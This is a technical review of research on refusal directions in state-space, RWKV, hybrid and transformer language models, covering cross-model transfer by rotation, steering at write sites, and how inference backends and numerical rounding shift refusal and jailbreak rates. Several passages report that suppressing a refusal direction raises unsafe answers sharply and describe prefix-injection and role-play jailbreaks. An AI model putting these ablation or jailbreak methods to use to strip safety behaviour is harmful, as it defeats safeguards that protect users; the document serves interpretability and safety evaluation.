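*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) mainly studies Falcon-Mamba and extends the main tests to RWKV-6 and Zamba2. The researchers first trained classifiers on different parts of Falcon-Mamba's layers to separate harmful from harmless prompts with matched wording. A classifier trained only on surface features scored 0.54, close to chance. Classifiers trained on B and C scored 0.79 and 0.78, while those trained on the step size Δ and the layer output scored 0.95 and 0.99.

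Refusal does not seem to depend on Δ, although harmfulness can be read from it with a score of 0.95. When the researchers replaced Δ with a constant average, the model refused 23 of 24 harmful requests, compared with 22 before the change.

A related test on Codestral-Mamba, a code model, shows why the baseline refusal rate matters. A classifier separated harmful from harmless prompts perfectly, but adding the refusal direction never made the model refuse before its text became incoherent. The researchers attribute this failure to the model's light safety training rather than its architecture, because it rarely refuses even without the intervention.

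### Rotations and flexible maps

To test whether two models represent refusal in the same way, the researchers ran both on the same prompts and looked for a map from one model's activations to the other's. Let X_s be the activations of the source model and X_t those of the target. A flexible linear map W and a rotation R minimise similar errors:

W: minimise ‖W X_s − X_t‖² + λ‖W‖²

R: minimise ‖R X_s − X_t‖, subject to RᵀR = I

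The λ term keeps the entries of W from becoming too large. The condition on R allows it to rotate or reflect the activations but not stretch them. Finding R is an orthogonal Procrustes problem.

A match under a flexible map is weaker evidence because the map can send unrelated directions to the same place. In two dimensions, it can send both (1, 0) and (0, 1) to (1, 0). If (1, 0) is the target's refusal direction, both vectors will seem to have represented refusal. A rotation can't do this because it keeps the two vectors at right angles. In practice, some random directions had cosine similarities of up to 0.515 with the target's refusal direction after the flexible map, compared with the usual 1/64 or so for unrelated vectors.

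After a rotation, a harmfulness classifier from Llama scored 1.00 in Falcon-Mamba, the same as Falcon-Mamba's own classifier. When the researchers fitted the rotation on mismatched pairs of prompts, the rotated classifier's score fell to 0.33. They then held out each of eight prompt categories in turn, fitting the classifiers and the rotation on the other seven and testing on the one held out. Both classifiers averaged 0.95 and did worse on the same categories. On prompts about discrimination, the hardest category, the rotated classifier scored 0.75 and Falcon-Mamba's own scored 0.78.

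The researchers take this as evidence that the models share one representation, because a rotation has "no freedom to synthesize a direction". But any vector can be rotated onto any other of the same length, and a rotation in 4,096 dimensions has more than eight million adjustable parameters. They also fitted the rotation on harmful and harmless prompts, so it could have simply aligned the contrast between the two groups. After fitting, Llama's refusal direction had a cosine similarity of 0.998 with Falcon-Mamba's. Two nearly identical directions would work less well on the same categories, regardless of how the rotation had matched them.

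The mismatched prompts do not fully settle this, because pairing harmful prompts with harmless ones would also remove the contrast between the two groups. A stricter control would shuffle prompts only within each group. Fitting the rotation on unrelated text would be better still.

The match also depended on standardising each entry of the activation vectors before fitting the rotation. Without this step, the similarity was only 0.68 for Llama's direction and 0.35 for Mistral's, and suppressing the rotated direction barely affected refusal. The models therefore match after a rotation combined with a separate rescaling of each entry, which is a looser relationship than a rotation alone.

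The map can be useful even if it does not prove a shared representation. The researchers compared Llama's mapped direction with one estimated from scratch in Falcon-Mamba, using the same small number of labelled Falcon-Mamba prompts for both. On a category of harm excluded from the data for both directions, and at a 5% false alarm rate, the mapped direction detected 74.2% of harmful prompts and the new one 62.8%. A developer with few examples for a new architecture could therefore benefit from a direction found in an older one.

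### Results of the transfer tests

For the causal test, the researchers suppressed the rotated direction while each target model answered harmful requests. As a control, they used a random vector put through the same rotation, with any component along the target's refusal direction removed. The table gives the share of answers that Llama Guard 3 classified as unsafe.

| Target and write site | Source of direction | No intervention | Rotated refusal direction suppressed | Random direction suppressed |
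|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba, layer output | Llama | 10.5% | 44.0% | 9.0% |
| Falcon-Mamba, layer output | Mistral | 10.5% | 45.0% | 9.5% |
| RWKV-6, time-mix output | Llama | 3.0% | 54.7% | 32.3% |
| Zamba2, Mamba output | Llama | 8.9% | 93.3% | 22.8% |
| Zamba2, attention output | Llama | 8.9% | 16.7% | 8.9% |

The clearest result came from Falcon-Mamba, where the rotated directions had about as much effect as the model's own direction (41.5%), the random vectors had almost none, and the text stayed coherent. The effect also appeared in Falcon3-Mamba, a second state-space model, although that test used the flexible map. Suppressing the mapped direction raised unsafe answers from 0% to 25.5%, while suppressing a random direction left them at 0%.

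The researchers also tested the reverse rotation, from a state-space model to a transformer. Suppressing Falcon-Mamba's direction in Mistral raised the unsafe rate to 92.5%, but only 3% of those answers were coherent, so the researchers don't count this test as evidence.

The RWKV-6 result is much weaker. Suppressing a random vector raised unsafe answers by about 29 percentage points, more than half the rise from suppressing the refusal direction. The 95% confidence intervals do not overlap (49.0% to 60.2% for the refusal direction, 27.3% to 37.8% for the random vector), so the refusal direction has some specific effect, but the size of that effect depends on the scoring method. A keyword search gave only 28.3% for the refusal direction and 0.7% for the random vector, because it counted answers that opened with an apology and then complied as refusals.

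RWKV-6 seems to be sensitive to any change at the time-mix output. In a separate test with jailbreak prompts, adding a random vector there raised unsafe answers from 47.5% to 82.5%, while adding the refusal direction lowered them to 17.5%. An early version of this test found no effect at RWKV-6's write sites because the prompts lacked the model's chat format. All the RWKV-6 results come from one checkpoint, and the researchers had no second safety-trained release to test.

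In Zamba2, the effect at the Mamba output is large and specific, but its size depends on the strength of the intervention. At the first strength the researchers tried, the refusal direction gave 100% unsafe answers and the random direction 85%, but much of the text was incoherent. At a lower strength, where all the answers were coherent, the rates were 60% and 5%. The 93.3% in the table comes from an intermediate strength.

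The attention output in Zamba2 gave only 16.7%, and its confidence interval overlaps that of the random control, so the researchers do not treat the result as decisive. Zamba2 uses attention in so few layers that most of the refusal signal may accumulate through its Mamba components. The researchers roughly estimate that these components carry about seven times as much signal in total as attention does. They did not test this directly, so they describe it as a candidate explanation.

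### Whether the direction must come from the write site

The strongest architectural claim in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* is that researchers should estimate the refusal direction at a write site, because a direction estimated from the residual stream makes the generated text break down. The main evidence is a matched-magnitude control, which adds vectors of the same length in three arrangements. The researchers used prefix injection, a jailbreak that makes a model start its answer as though it had agreed to help. Without steering, both models gave unsafe answers 98% of the time.

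| Direction estimated at | Direction added at | Unsafe answers, Falcon-Mamba | Unsafe answers, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write site | Write site | 6% | 15% |
| Write site | Residual stream | 6% | 23% |
| Residual stream | Residual stream | 100% | 48% |

Adding the same direction to the residual stream instead of at the write site made no difference in Falcon-Mamba. In Mistral, it made a difference of eight percentage points, which could be noise with 100 prompts. Replacing the direction with one estimated in the residual stream made a much larger difference. In these two models, then, the source of the direction matters more than where the researcher adds it.

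Write sites also seem to separate concepts better. In Llama and Mistral, the refusal and role-play persona directions are similar in the residual stream, but their cosine similarity is only −0.11 to 0.17 at the attention output. In Mistral, adding the refusal direction and removing the persona direction at the attention output lowered the success rate of one role-play attack from 97% to 5%. With the same changes in the residual stream, the success rate was 100%, probably because removing the persona direction also removed most of the added refusal.

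However, the matched control used the strength that worked best for the write-site direction, and the researchers' own tests suggest that the residual direction needs a lower one. In Llama, with the text still fully coherent, a direction estimated in the residual stream lowered unsafe answers from 27.5% to 7.5%, while the write-site direction, estimated at the attention output, lowered them only to 20%. Each rate comes from only 40 prompts, so the order could change, but the residual direction clearly worked. The write-site direction did better in Mistral and Falcon-Mamba.

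Zamba2 also has a residual direction that is usable at one strength, where it lowered unsafe answers from 36.7% to 1.7% and the text stayed coherent. At 1.5 times that strength, unsafe answers rose to 88.3%, so a researcher could easily miss the range in which it works.

Earlier studies of dense transformers also found usable directions in the residual stream. The researchers explain this by the size of the activations. The residual stream accumulates every layer's output, so its activations are much larger than those at a write site, about 28 times as large in Mistral. The same relative strength therefore produces a much larger push in the residual stream, where the directions work only in a narrow range of low relative strengths. The researchers' main tests began above that range.

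This explanation is plausible for steering, but it doesn't cover the ablation results of Arditi and colleagues and Wollschläger and colleagues, who also used residual directions. The number of layers steered may also matter. The 2024 study added its direction at one layer, while the main steering tests in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* add directions at eight. These additions accumulate in the residual stream, so a relative strength of 0.25 at each layer could total twice the activation's length.

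In the transfer experiments, the researchers took a refusal direction from Llama's residual stream and rotated it into RWKV-6 and Zamba2. Suppressing it in Zamba2 had the largest effect of all. The rotation may have corrected a poor estimate, but the result is hard to reconcile with a strict rule that useful directions come only from write sites.

The residual stream of RWKV-6 behaved differently from the others. Adding a refusal direction four times as long as the typical activation left the rate of unsafe answers at 47.5% and the text coherent, although an addition that large would normally ruin a model's output. A replication should therefore first confirm that the change reaches the later layers, for example by replacing the whole activation with zeros and checking that the text becomes incoherent.

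These results support a weaker rule that directions from write sites often work over a wider range of strengths than residual directions, though residual directions can also work. Researchers studying a new architecture should estimate directions in both places and tune the strength separately for each before reporting a failure.

### Two other transfer studies

*Universal Refusal Circuits Across LLMs* (Cristofano, 2026) reports transferring a refusal intervention from a dense model, Qwen3-VL-8B, to a mixture-of-experts model, whose refusal rate fell from 94% to 8%. A random direction lowered the rate by only 0.8 percentage points. The intervention hardly changed accuracy on a maths test. It changed only the attention components, so if the result holds, refusal in that model can be controlled without changing any expert.

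The evidence is weak, however. The tables list the target as GPT-OSS-20B, but a note describes it as an anonymised internal research model, so it is unclear which model a replication should use. The method also rebuilds the refusal direction from 20 concepts measured in the target, including contrasts between compliant and refusing responses and between harmful and benign requests, although Cristofano says it uses no refusal data from the target. These contrasts could have introduced the target's own refusal direction into the result, as a flexible map can.

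A model also may not be able to use another model's activations even when they closely match its own. In *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, Zhang and Xin (2026) mapped activations from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M while the models answered multi-step reasoning questions. The mapped activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.97 with the larger model's own. Adding them to the larger model raised the share of responses containing the correct answer only from 8.8% to 9.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. Replacing the model's own activations with them lowered the share to 0.3%, or 0.8% after correcting their length. Reinserting the model's own activations with the same code changed nothing, so the code did not cause the drop.

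This result is compatible with the refusal transfers, because the larger Pythia model had to use detailed information about a particular question, while a refusal direction only has to push an answer towards or away from refusal. The test also covers only one pair of models, and the larger one rarely answered correctly to begin with. The result still shows why claims that refusal transfers need a causal test in the target model.

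### Diffusion language models

Masked diffusion language models start from hidden tokens and fill them in over several passes, instead of generating text from left to right. A hook point must therefore specify the pass as well as the layer and token position. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* cites *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* for the finding that a direction copied from one model to another without a map does not transfer. In its own measurements, the source and target refusal directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.01 before mapping, which is consistent with that finding.

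## Why the same weights can produce different activations

Backends differ in rounding and the order of operations, which usually changes activations only slightly. Whether these changes affect refusal depends on their size, their direction, and how close the model was to switching between refusing and complying.

### Rounding and the order of addition

Many language models run in bfloat16 (BF16), a 16-bit number format that keeps only seven binary digits after the leading one. Between 256 and 512, the numbers it can represent are therefore 2 apart: 256, 258, 260 and so on. The sum 256 + 1 falls halfway between two of them, and the standard rule rounds it down to 256. The result of adding 1 twice then depends on the order:

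(256 + 1) + 1 = 256

256 + (1 + 1) = 258

In the first line, rounding removes each 1 as soon as it is added. In the second, the two 1s are added together before being combined with the large number. The same thing can happen in the residual stream, where a component may add a small value to an entry that is already large.

BF16 values are spaced more closely at smaller magnitudes, but the order of addition can still change the result. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) add 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in BF16. Adding the two small numbers first gives about 1.008, while adding them to 1.0 one at a time gives exactly 1.0. In FP32, a 32-bit format with 23 binary digits after the leading one, both orders give the same answer.

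Many backends therefore use FP32 inside their kernels, the small programs that carry out single operations on a graphics processor (GPU). *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) reports that kernels for matrix multiplication and attention commonly keep their running totals in FP32. This reduces the error but does not remove it, because the kernel usually rounds its final total back to BF16. Suppose one order of addition gives 256.9999 and another gives 257.0001. The totals differ by only 0.0002, but the first rounds to 256 and the second to 258.

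### Where the order changes in a forward pass

Most of the arithmetic in a model is matrix multiplication. Each entry of the result is a sum of thousands of products, which a GPU can compute in one sequence or divide among several processing units. The second method, called split-K, can change a sum of four products from ((a + b) + c) + d to (a + b) + (c + d). Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLM-42* that the shape of the matrices determines whether a kernel uses split-K and how many parts it creates.

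Attention kernels can also process the earlier tokens in groups and then combine the results. Normalisation, which rescales a token's vector before a component uses it, adds up values from all the vector's entries. Both operations involve long sums, so their results can differ slightly when the terms are grouped differently.

The shapes change because a server processes several requests as a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how many people are using the server. *CoRun* (2026) illustrates this with a kernel that adds the same row of four numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. In 2025, Thinking Machines Lab identified changing batch size as the main reason that the same request can get different answers from a server. Simon Willison quotes the lab's argument that the older explanation, parallel threads finishing in an unpredictable order, rarely applies to the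 kernels that language models use. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test by the lab in which 1,000 runs of one prompt through a large Qwen3 model gave 80 different outputs, even though the model always chose the most probable token.

Backends also divide long prompts into chunks, and the boundaries can depend on other users' requests. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives an example with two 6,000-token prompts and a maximum chunk size of 8,192 tokens. The first chunk holds the whole first prompt and 2,192 tokens of the second. If the first prompt were shorter, the backend would split the second at a different point, and the attention kernel would group that prompt's tokens differently.

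Caching can have a similar effect. When several requests begin with the same text, a backend can reuse the stored results for that text and process only the rest, which changes the shapes again. LMSYS tested this with Qwen3-8B and found that, at one length of shared text, 50 trials produced up to 18 different outputs in SGLang's normal mode, depending on the attention software, and only one in its deterministic mode.

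When a model is too large or too slow on one GPU, tensor parallelism can split each weight matrix across several. For some multiplications, each GPU computes separate entries of the result, so the number of GPUs does not affect the order of any sum. For others, each GPU computes a partial sum for every entry, and these partial sums are then added together. Zhang and colleagues show that the second kind includes the last multiplication in both the attention component and the MLP. In a dense transformer, the outputs of these multiplications are the write sites, so changing the number of GPUs changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding of the values that enter the residual stream.

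Quantisation, which stores the weights at lower precision to save memory, causes a different kind of error. If the nearest available values are 0.10 and 0.15, a weight of 0.137 becomes 0.15 for every prompt and on every run. Exact arithmetic would not correct this, because two backends that run a model at different precisions are using different weights. Karvonen and colleagues compressed activations into short fingerprints and could distinguish 4-bit models from ordinary numerical variation almost perfectly with just two output tokens.

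### Precision, batch size and GPU count

Yuan and colleagues measured how much these differences affect a model's answers. They ran four models in vLLM under 12 configurations, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. They kept the weights, prompts and greedy decoding the same. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 configurations on two sets of maths problems, AIME'24 and MATH500.

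| Model | AIME'24, BF16 | AIME'24, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15% | 0% | 1.04% | 0.12% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60% | 0% | 1.59% | 0.23% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71% | 0% | 0.83% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92% | 0% | 0.94% | 0.13% |

The 9.15% looks large partly because AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so each answer is worth 3.3 percentage points. On the much larger MATH500, accuracy varied by about 1% in every model. The first two models also write long chains of reasoning, which gives small errors more chances to change the answer. Accuracy usually varied less with FP16, a 16-bit format with ten binary digits after the leading one, than with BF16.

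Accuracy was much more stable than the individual outputs, so a benchmark score can stay almost the same even when most of the outputs change. In BF16, the outputs of DeepSeek's Qwen model diverged on over 90% of the MATH500 problems, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

Yuan and colleagues also found that, within this model, the probabilities of the chosen tokens varied more with four GPUs than with two and, surprisingly, more with small batches than with large ones. They suggest that small batches need more sequential steps, which accumulate more rounding error, but they did not test this. These comparisons cover only one model, which is not enough evidence to assume that large batches are safer.

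### Changing only the other prompts in the batch

An answer can change even when the batch size is fixed. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) ran the same prompt ten times alongside different prompts, with the same batch size, GPU and software. In ordinary padded batching, the other prompts in the batch affect the number of filler tokens and therefore the shape of the calculation.

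Across 1,316 single-GPU conditions, only 52.59% of pairs of runs produced the same 500-token output, and only 35.93% had the same 20 highest-scoring tokens, with the same scores, at every step. These averages include runs with a batch size of one, where the outputs agreed, so agreement was lower among runs with larger batches. In a smaller test of one Gemma model on two GPUs, agreement fell from 100% at a batch size of one to 21.8% at a batch size of eight.

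The agreement at a batch size of one depended on the choice of attention software. In a separate test on an H100 GPU, Qi and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on a 117-token prompt that was alone in its batch. PyTorch used an attention kernel from NVIDIA's cuDNN library by default, and three runs of one setup gave three different outputs. When the team disabled this kernel and the reduced-precision format TF32, every run gave identical scores.

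In one of these runs, the outputs diverged at step 280, where a token's score changed from 24.625 to 24.5. BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so a change of one rounding step was enough to alter the choice of token.

Gond and colleagues assume that kernels in a forward pass give the same result for the same input, but the cuDNN test is an exception. That test covered only one prompt, and the team that ran it did not identify which operation inside the kernel varied. Still, it shows that a batch size of one does not guarantee repeatability. A similar fault, or a change in batching, might explain why 7% of harmless prompts changed from refusal to compliance between the two Gemma runs that Nguyen and colleagues compared.

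### Near-ties between experts

In a dense model, a small error in an activation usually causes a small error in the next one. In a mixture-of-experts model, it can also change which experts process the token. *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) describes this risk with a margin:

γₖ = g₍ₖ₎ − g₍ₖ₊₁₎

Here k is the number of experts the router selects, g₍ₖ₎ is the score of the last expert selected, and g₍ₖ₊₁₎ is the score of the first one left out. Suppose a router selects eight experts, and the experts ranked eighth and ninth have scores of 1.203 and 1.202. An error that lowers the eighth score by 0.002 swaps them. The layer's output then changes by roughly the difference between the two experts' weighted outputs, which can be large however small the error was.

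*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) finds that 62% to 79% of routing decisions in OLMoE and a Qwen3 mixture-of-experts model were near-ties, with a margin of 0.1 or less. Quantising these models changed some of their predicted tokens, and holding the routing fixed removed 7% to 15% of those changes at 4 bits and 48% to 66% at 8 bits. Routing's larger share at 8 bits makes sense because the other errors are smaller there, although some of it may come from exact ties between router scores.

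Hardware differences alone can change the expert routing. *Measuring and Reducing Cross-Vendor Mismatch in Language Models* (2026) compares OLMoE on AMD and NVIDIA hardware with the same inputs. In BF16, the two platforms selected the same eight experts at 99.5% of token positions in the first layer, but at only 82% to 85% in the last three layers. Most of the first-layer disagreements were near-ties. Disagreements in later layers probably also reflect errors that built up in earlier ones.

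Using FP32, a more precise format, on the AMD side made the agreement worse, with only 92.9% of positions matching in the first layer. Yuan and colleagues found that FP32 makes results more stable when every configuration uses it. However, higher precision in only one backend can move that backend's results away from a BF16 reference, so a comparison needs the same precision on both sides.

Batching can also affect routing even without rounding error. Karvonen and colleagues note that some implementations limit how many tokens each expert can process. If other requests in the batch fill an expert's quota, a token may have to use a different expert.

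### Batch-invariant kernels and their limits

A batch-invariant kernel adds up each token's values in the same order regardless of batch size. It might, for example, compute each sum on one processing unit instead of dividing it among several (split-K). Thinking Machines Lab released such kernels in 2025, and vLLM and SGLang have since adopted the approach.

Fixing the order removes some of the optimisations that make batching fast. In a test by Gond and colleagues, a batch-invariant matrix multiplication ran at 194 trillion operations per second, compared with 527 trillion for the standard one. With two of its attention options, SGLang's deterministic mode was about 34% slower on average than its normal mode. The deterministic mode did not yet support mixture-of-experts models when LMSYS described it in September 2025.

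Outputs can still vary with the number of GPUs when using batch-invariant kernels. Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on the AIME'24 problems under 12 combinations of batch size and GPU count. Standard kernels gave a different output for every combination, and batch-invariant kernels still gave about eight different outputs per problem.

To fix this, the team made the GPUs add their partial sums in a fixed tree-shaped order that is the same for one GPU as for eight. All 12 combinations then gave the same output. The team also put these kernels into both vLLM and FSDP, a framework for training models, and Qwen3-8B produced identical probabilities in the two. This required both to use the same kernels, and the full method was 22% to 63% slower than standard inference. Batch-invariant kernels in two separate backends could each be repeatable and still add numbers in different orders.

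Other solutions keep the standard kernels. Qi and colleagues fix the amount of padding so that a protected prompt's calculation always has the same shape. This added less than 1% to the running time in PyTorch, but the guarantee holds only for a single GPU type, GPU count and set of software. Gond and colleagues recheck the generated tokens in a fixed order and discard any that differ.

*Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) instead replaces floating-point numbers with integers, whose sums do not depend on the order of addition. This also makes the choice of experts repeatable, but refusal measurements from such a system would still need to be compared with those from the original model.

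Repeatability is also not evidence of robustness. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, a deterministic backend always picks the same one, and the researcher may never notice how close the scores were. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) make a broader version of this argument in *Stochastic CHAOS* and recommend evaluating safety over many varied outputs. A deterministic mode is still useful for checking whether a difference comes from the researcher's code or from rounding.

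### The effect on a refusal score

Suppose one backend produces the activation h at the hook point and another produces h + δ, where δ is the numerical error. The refusal score is the projection r̂ · h, so it changes by

r̂ · δ = ‖δ‖ cos φ

where ‖δ‖ is the length of the error and φ is its angle to the refusal direction. A cosine is never greater than 1 or less than −1, so the score cannot move by more than ‖δ‖. It moves that far only if the error lies exactly along the refusal direction.

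If the error is equally likely to point in any direction, the typical change is much smaller. An activation vector with d entries has d perpendicular axes, and the researcher can choose them so that one is the refusal direction. The squared parts of the error along all the axes add up to ‖δ‖². On average, each axis gets an equal share, ‖δ‖²/d. The typical (root-mean-square) change in the score is therefore

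‖δ‖ / √d

As an invented example, let d = 4,096 and ‖δ‖ = 1, and suppose harmful prompts score 20 points higher than harmless ones on average. The typical change in score is 1/64, or about 0.016, which is less than a thousandth of the gap. The worst-case change is 1, or 5% of the gap.

Only prompts with scores near the monitor's threshold are at risk of crossing it. If 1,000 prompts had scores spread evenly over those 20 points, each point would contain 50 prompts. Shifting every score by 0.016 would move about one prompt across the threshold, while shifting every score by 1 would move about 50.

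### The effect on the estimated direction

Errors in the activations also affect the estimate of the refusal direction. Suppose the second backend gives r + e instead of r. The shortest distance from the tip of r to the line along r + e is ‖r‖ sin θ, where θ is the angle between the two vectors. The error e joins the tip of r to a point on that line, so it must be at least this long. If e is shorter than r, then

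sin θ ≤ ‖e‖ / ‖r‖

In the invented example, let ‖e‖ = 1 and ‖r‖ = 20. The sine of the angle between the two estimates is then at most 0.05, so the direction turns by less than three degrees and the cosine similarity is at least √(1 − 0.05²), or about 0.9987.

Averaging over many prompts often makes the estimate more stable than this. If the errors on different prompts are independent and each has length 1, a difference in means from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts has an error of about √(2/128) = 0.125. The cosine similarity would then be about 0.99998.

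An error that is the same on every prompt cancels in the subtraction but shifts every score by the same amount, so a change of backend could leave the direction unchanged and still make the old threshold wrong.

In the reproduction on Qwen-1.8B-Chat, directions from batched and single prompts had cosine similarities of around 0.95. Under the bound, a similarity of 0.95 requires an error of at least 31% of the length of r. This seems too large for rounding alone after averaging over many prompts, so the padding itself is a likelier cause.

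### When errors are not randomly oriented

The 1/√d estimate depends on the error having no preferred direction, and quantisation is the clearest reason to doubt this. Quantisation introduces the same weight errors for every prompt, so similar prompts will tend to have similar activation errors. If the errors on harmful prompts share a component along the refusal direction, averaging over more prompts will not remove it. Karvonen and colleagues show that quantisation detectably changes the activations, but one cannot tell from their random projections whether the change lies along the refusal direction. A researcher using a quantised model therefore has to measure the shift rather than assume it is small.

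The assumption also fails when a few entries of the activation are much larger than the rest. BF16 numbers are 4 apart between 512 and 1,024, but only about 0.008 apart just above 1, so most of the rounding error can end up in the few largest entries. Suppose a single step of 4 in one entry near 1,000 is the only change. The score changes by 0.4 if the refusal direction has a value of 0.1 at that entry, and not at all if the value is 0. For a randomly oriented error of the same size, we would expect a change of only 4/64, or about 0.06.

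The errors caused by routing changes can also be far from random. When the router replaces one expert with another, the error is the difference between their outputs. Marbut and colleagues found that a single expert's output can contain a direction with a strong effect on refusal. Even in dense models, later layers transform an early error as they would any other change to the activation, so they may amplify some directions more than others.

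The worst-case bound holds in all these situations because it does not depend on the direction of the error. The bound on the angle also holds, as long as the researcher measures ‖e‖ instead of deriving it by assuming that errors on different prompts are independent.

### Why text can diverge when the direction barely moves

Activations change gradually, but greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so a small change in activations can change the output. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65%. Once the model chooses a different word, the rest of the answer can change because the model is processing different text, rather than because of rounding.

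Gond and colleagues measured this in Llama-3.1-8B by comparing answers generated one at a time with answers generated under normal batching. The paired answers usually matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, and most diverged almost immediately after it.

Long answers are likely to diverge even when each token rarely changes. If each token had an independent 0.13% chance of changing, two 500-token answers would match completely only about 52% of the time. Qi and colleagues found a similar rate of agreement, although the real chance of a change varies from token to token.

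A model usually shows within its first few words whether it is refusing. If responses from two backends both begin with "I cannot help with that" and then give different explanations, both are still refusals. On a borderline prompt where "I" and "Sure" are almost tied as the first token, a single rounding step can change a refusal into compliance, even though the activations and the refusal direction are nearly the same. A refusal score read at the end of the prompt avoids part of this problem because the model hasn't generated any text yet.

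## How much the backend changes refusals and other outputs

Changing the inference backend can shift a benchmark score by more than ten percentage points, even when the weights stay the same. The largest shifts come from default settings, which users can correct, that change the prompt or the choice of tokens. Rounding and related details have smaller effects. There is much less evidence about refusal, and none of it measures a refusal direction.

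### Five engines compared with transformers

In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) compared Hugging Face transformers with vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, LMDeploy and Ollama, which is built on llama.cpp. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, three Qwen3 models and DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B on mathematics, science, factual questions and coding. They ran each model in FP16 with greedy decoding, one prompt at a time, on the same type of GPU, and repeated each test with 12 random seeds. They applied the chat templates themselves so that every backend would receive the same prompt.

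The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 maths word problems, and the success rate of adversarial prompts from JailbreakBench.

| Backend | GSM8K, Llama | GSM8K, DeepSeek | Attack success, Llama | Attack success, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| transformers | 84.2% | 78.5% | 2.0% | 48.9% |
| llama.cpp | 84.2% | 78.2% | 2.0% | 48.2% |
| LMDeploy | 84.5% | 73.5% | 2.0% | 47.3% |
| Ollama | 74.3% | 61.9% | 2.0% | 42.9% |
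| SGLang | 84.2% | 78.2% | 2.0% | 47.1% |
| vLLM | 83.9% | 78.3% | 2.0% | 51.8% |

The largest difference in the study was 16.6 points, between transformers and Ollama for DeepSeek on GSM8K. It stayed about the same on a different GPU and with random sampling instead of greedy decoding. The three Qwen3 models varied by less than 0.4 points on GSM8K across all six backends.

Individual answers changed more than the scores did. DeepSeek's final answer differed between Ollama and transformers on 27.4% of the GSM8K questions. Some of these changes corrected a wrong answer or replaced one wrong answer with another, so they did not lower the score.

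### Attack success on JailbreakBench

DeepSeek's attack success rate varied by 8.9 points, from 42.9% in Ollama to 51.8% in vLLM. Llama's rate was 2% in every backend. Llama may refuse these prompts so firmly that small changes make no difference, but a rate this close to zero also leaves little room for a backend to lower it.

Some of the variation in DeepSeek's rate probably comes from the judge, GPT-4o mini. On the transformers backend, the rate had a standard deviation of 0.8 points across seeds, even though the model's GSM8K score was identical every time. The factual benchmark, which used the same judge, also varied between seeds. A gap as small as that between 48.9% and 48.2% may therefore be noise. Without Ollama, the spread between backends falls from 8.9 points to 4.7.

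An attack counts as failed if the model refuses or if its answer is too muddled or incomplete to be harmful, so the lower rate in Ollama does not necessarily mean that the model refused more often. DeepSeek also did worse at maths in Ollama, and its answers to science questions were on average over 9,000 tokens shorter than in transformers. Pape and colleagues looked for the causes of the backend differences only on the maths and science benchmarks, so the cause of the safety difference is unknown.

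### Hidden defaults

Two default settings explain most of Ollama's low maths scores. One adds a beginning-of-sequence token, a marker that some models expect at the start of a text. The chat template had already added this token, but Ollama added a second one, even with the option to send the prompt unmodified turned on. LMDeploy also duplicated the token for DeepSeek.

The second is a repetition penalty of 1.1, which lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared, usually by dividing positive scores by the penalty. Suppose "I" has a score of 22 and "Sure" has 21 for the first token of an answer. If "I" appeared in the prompt and the penalty covers the prompt, its score falls to 20, and the answer begins with "Sure". A default like this could turn a refusal into compliance without changing any activation before the first token.

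Pape and colleagues removed these settings and several optimisations one at a time. The table shows how each removal changed accuracy on GSM8K, in percentage points.

| Change | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Ollama without the extra token | +8.34 | +7.35 |
| Ollama without the repetition penalty | +1.67 | +11.67 |
| LMDeploy without the extra token | Not applicable | +4.70 |
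| LMDeploy with PyTorch's rule for ties | −0.45 | +0.06 |
| Prefix caching off, four backends | −1.06 to +0.46 | −0.47 to +0.46 |
| CUDA graphs off, two backends | 0 to +0.15 | 0 to +0.15 |

For Llama, the two Ollama corrections add up to about 10 points, almost exactly the gap between Ollama and transformers. For DeepSeek, they add up to 19 points, more than the 16.6-point gap, so their effects must overlap. With the extra token removed from LMDeploy, DeepSeek's scores in every backend except Ollama are within 0.25 points of each other. Rounding can therefore explain little of the variation on this benchmark.

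### Caching, kernels and tie-breaking

The other causes did not change scores in a consistent direction. Turning off prefix caching, which reuses stored results when prompts share their opening text, raised DeepSeek's GPQA score by 3.54 points in Ollama and lowered it by 0.51 points in llama.cpp. GPQA, the science benchmark, has only 198 questions, so these changes equal seven questions and one question, respectively. Disabling CUDA graphs, which record a series of GPU operations and replay them together, changed GPQA scores by at most 1.52 points.

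Backends can also differ in how they resolve exact ties. When two tokens have the same FP16 score, PyTorch picks the one with the lower number in the vocabulary, while LMDeploy picks whichever its parallel kernel returns. Applying PyTorch's rule in LMDeploy lowered DeepSeek's GPQA score from 35.86% to 32.32%. This also explains the only case where a backend reversed the order of two models. Qwen3 4B beat DeepSeek on GPQA in transformers, but DeepSeek narrowly led in LMDeploy until PyTorch's rule was applied.

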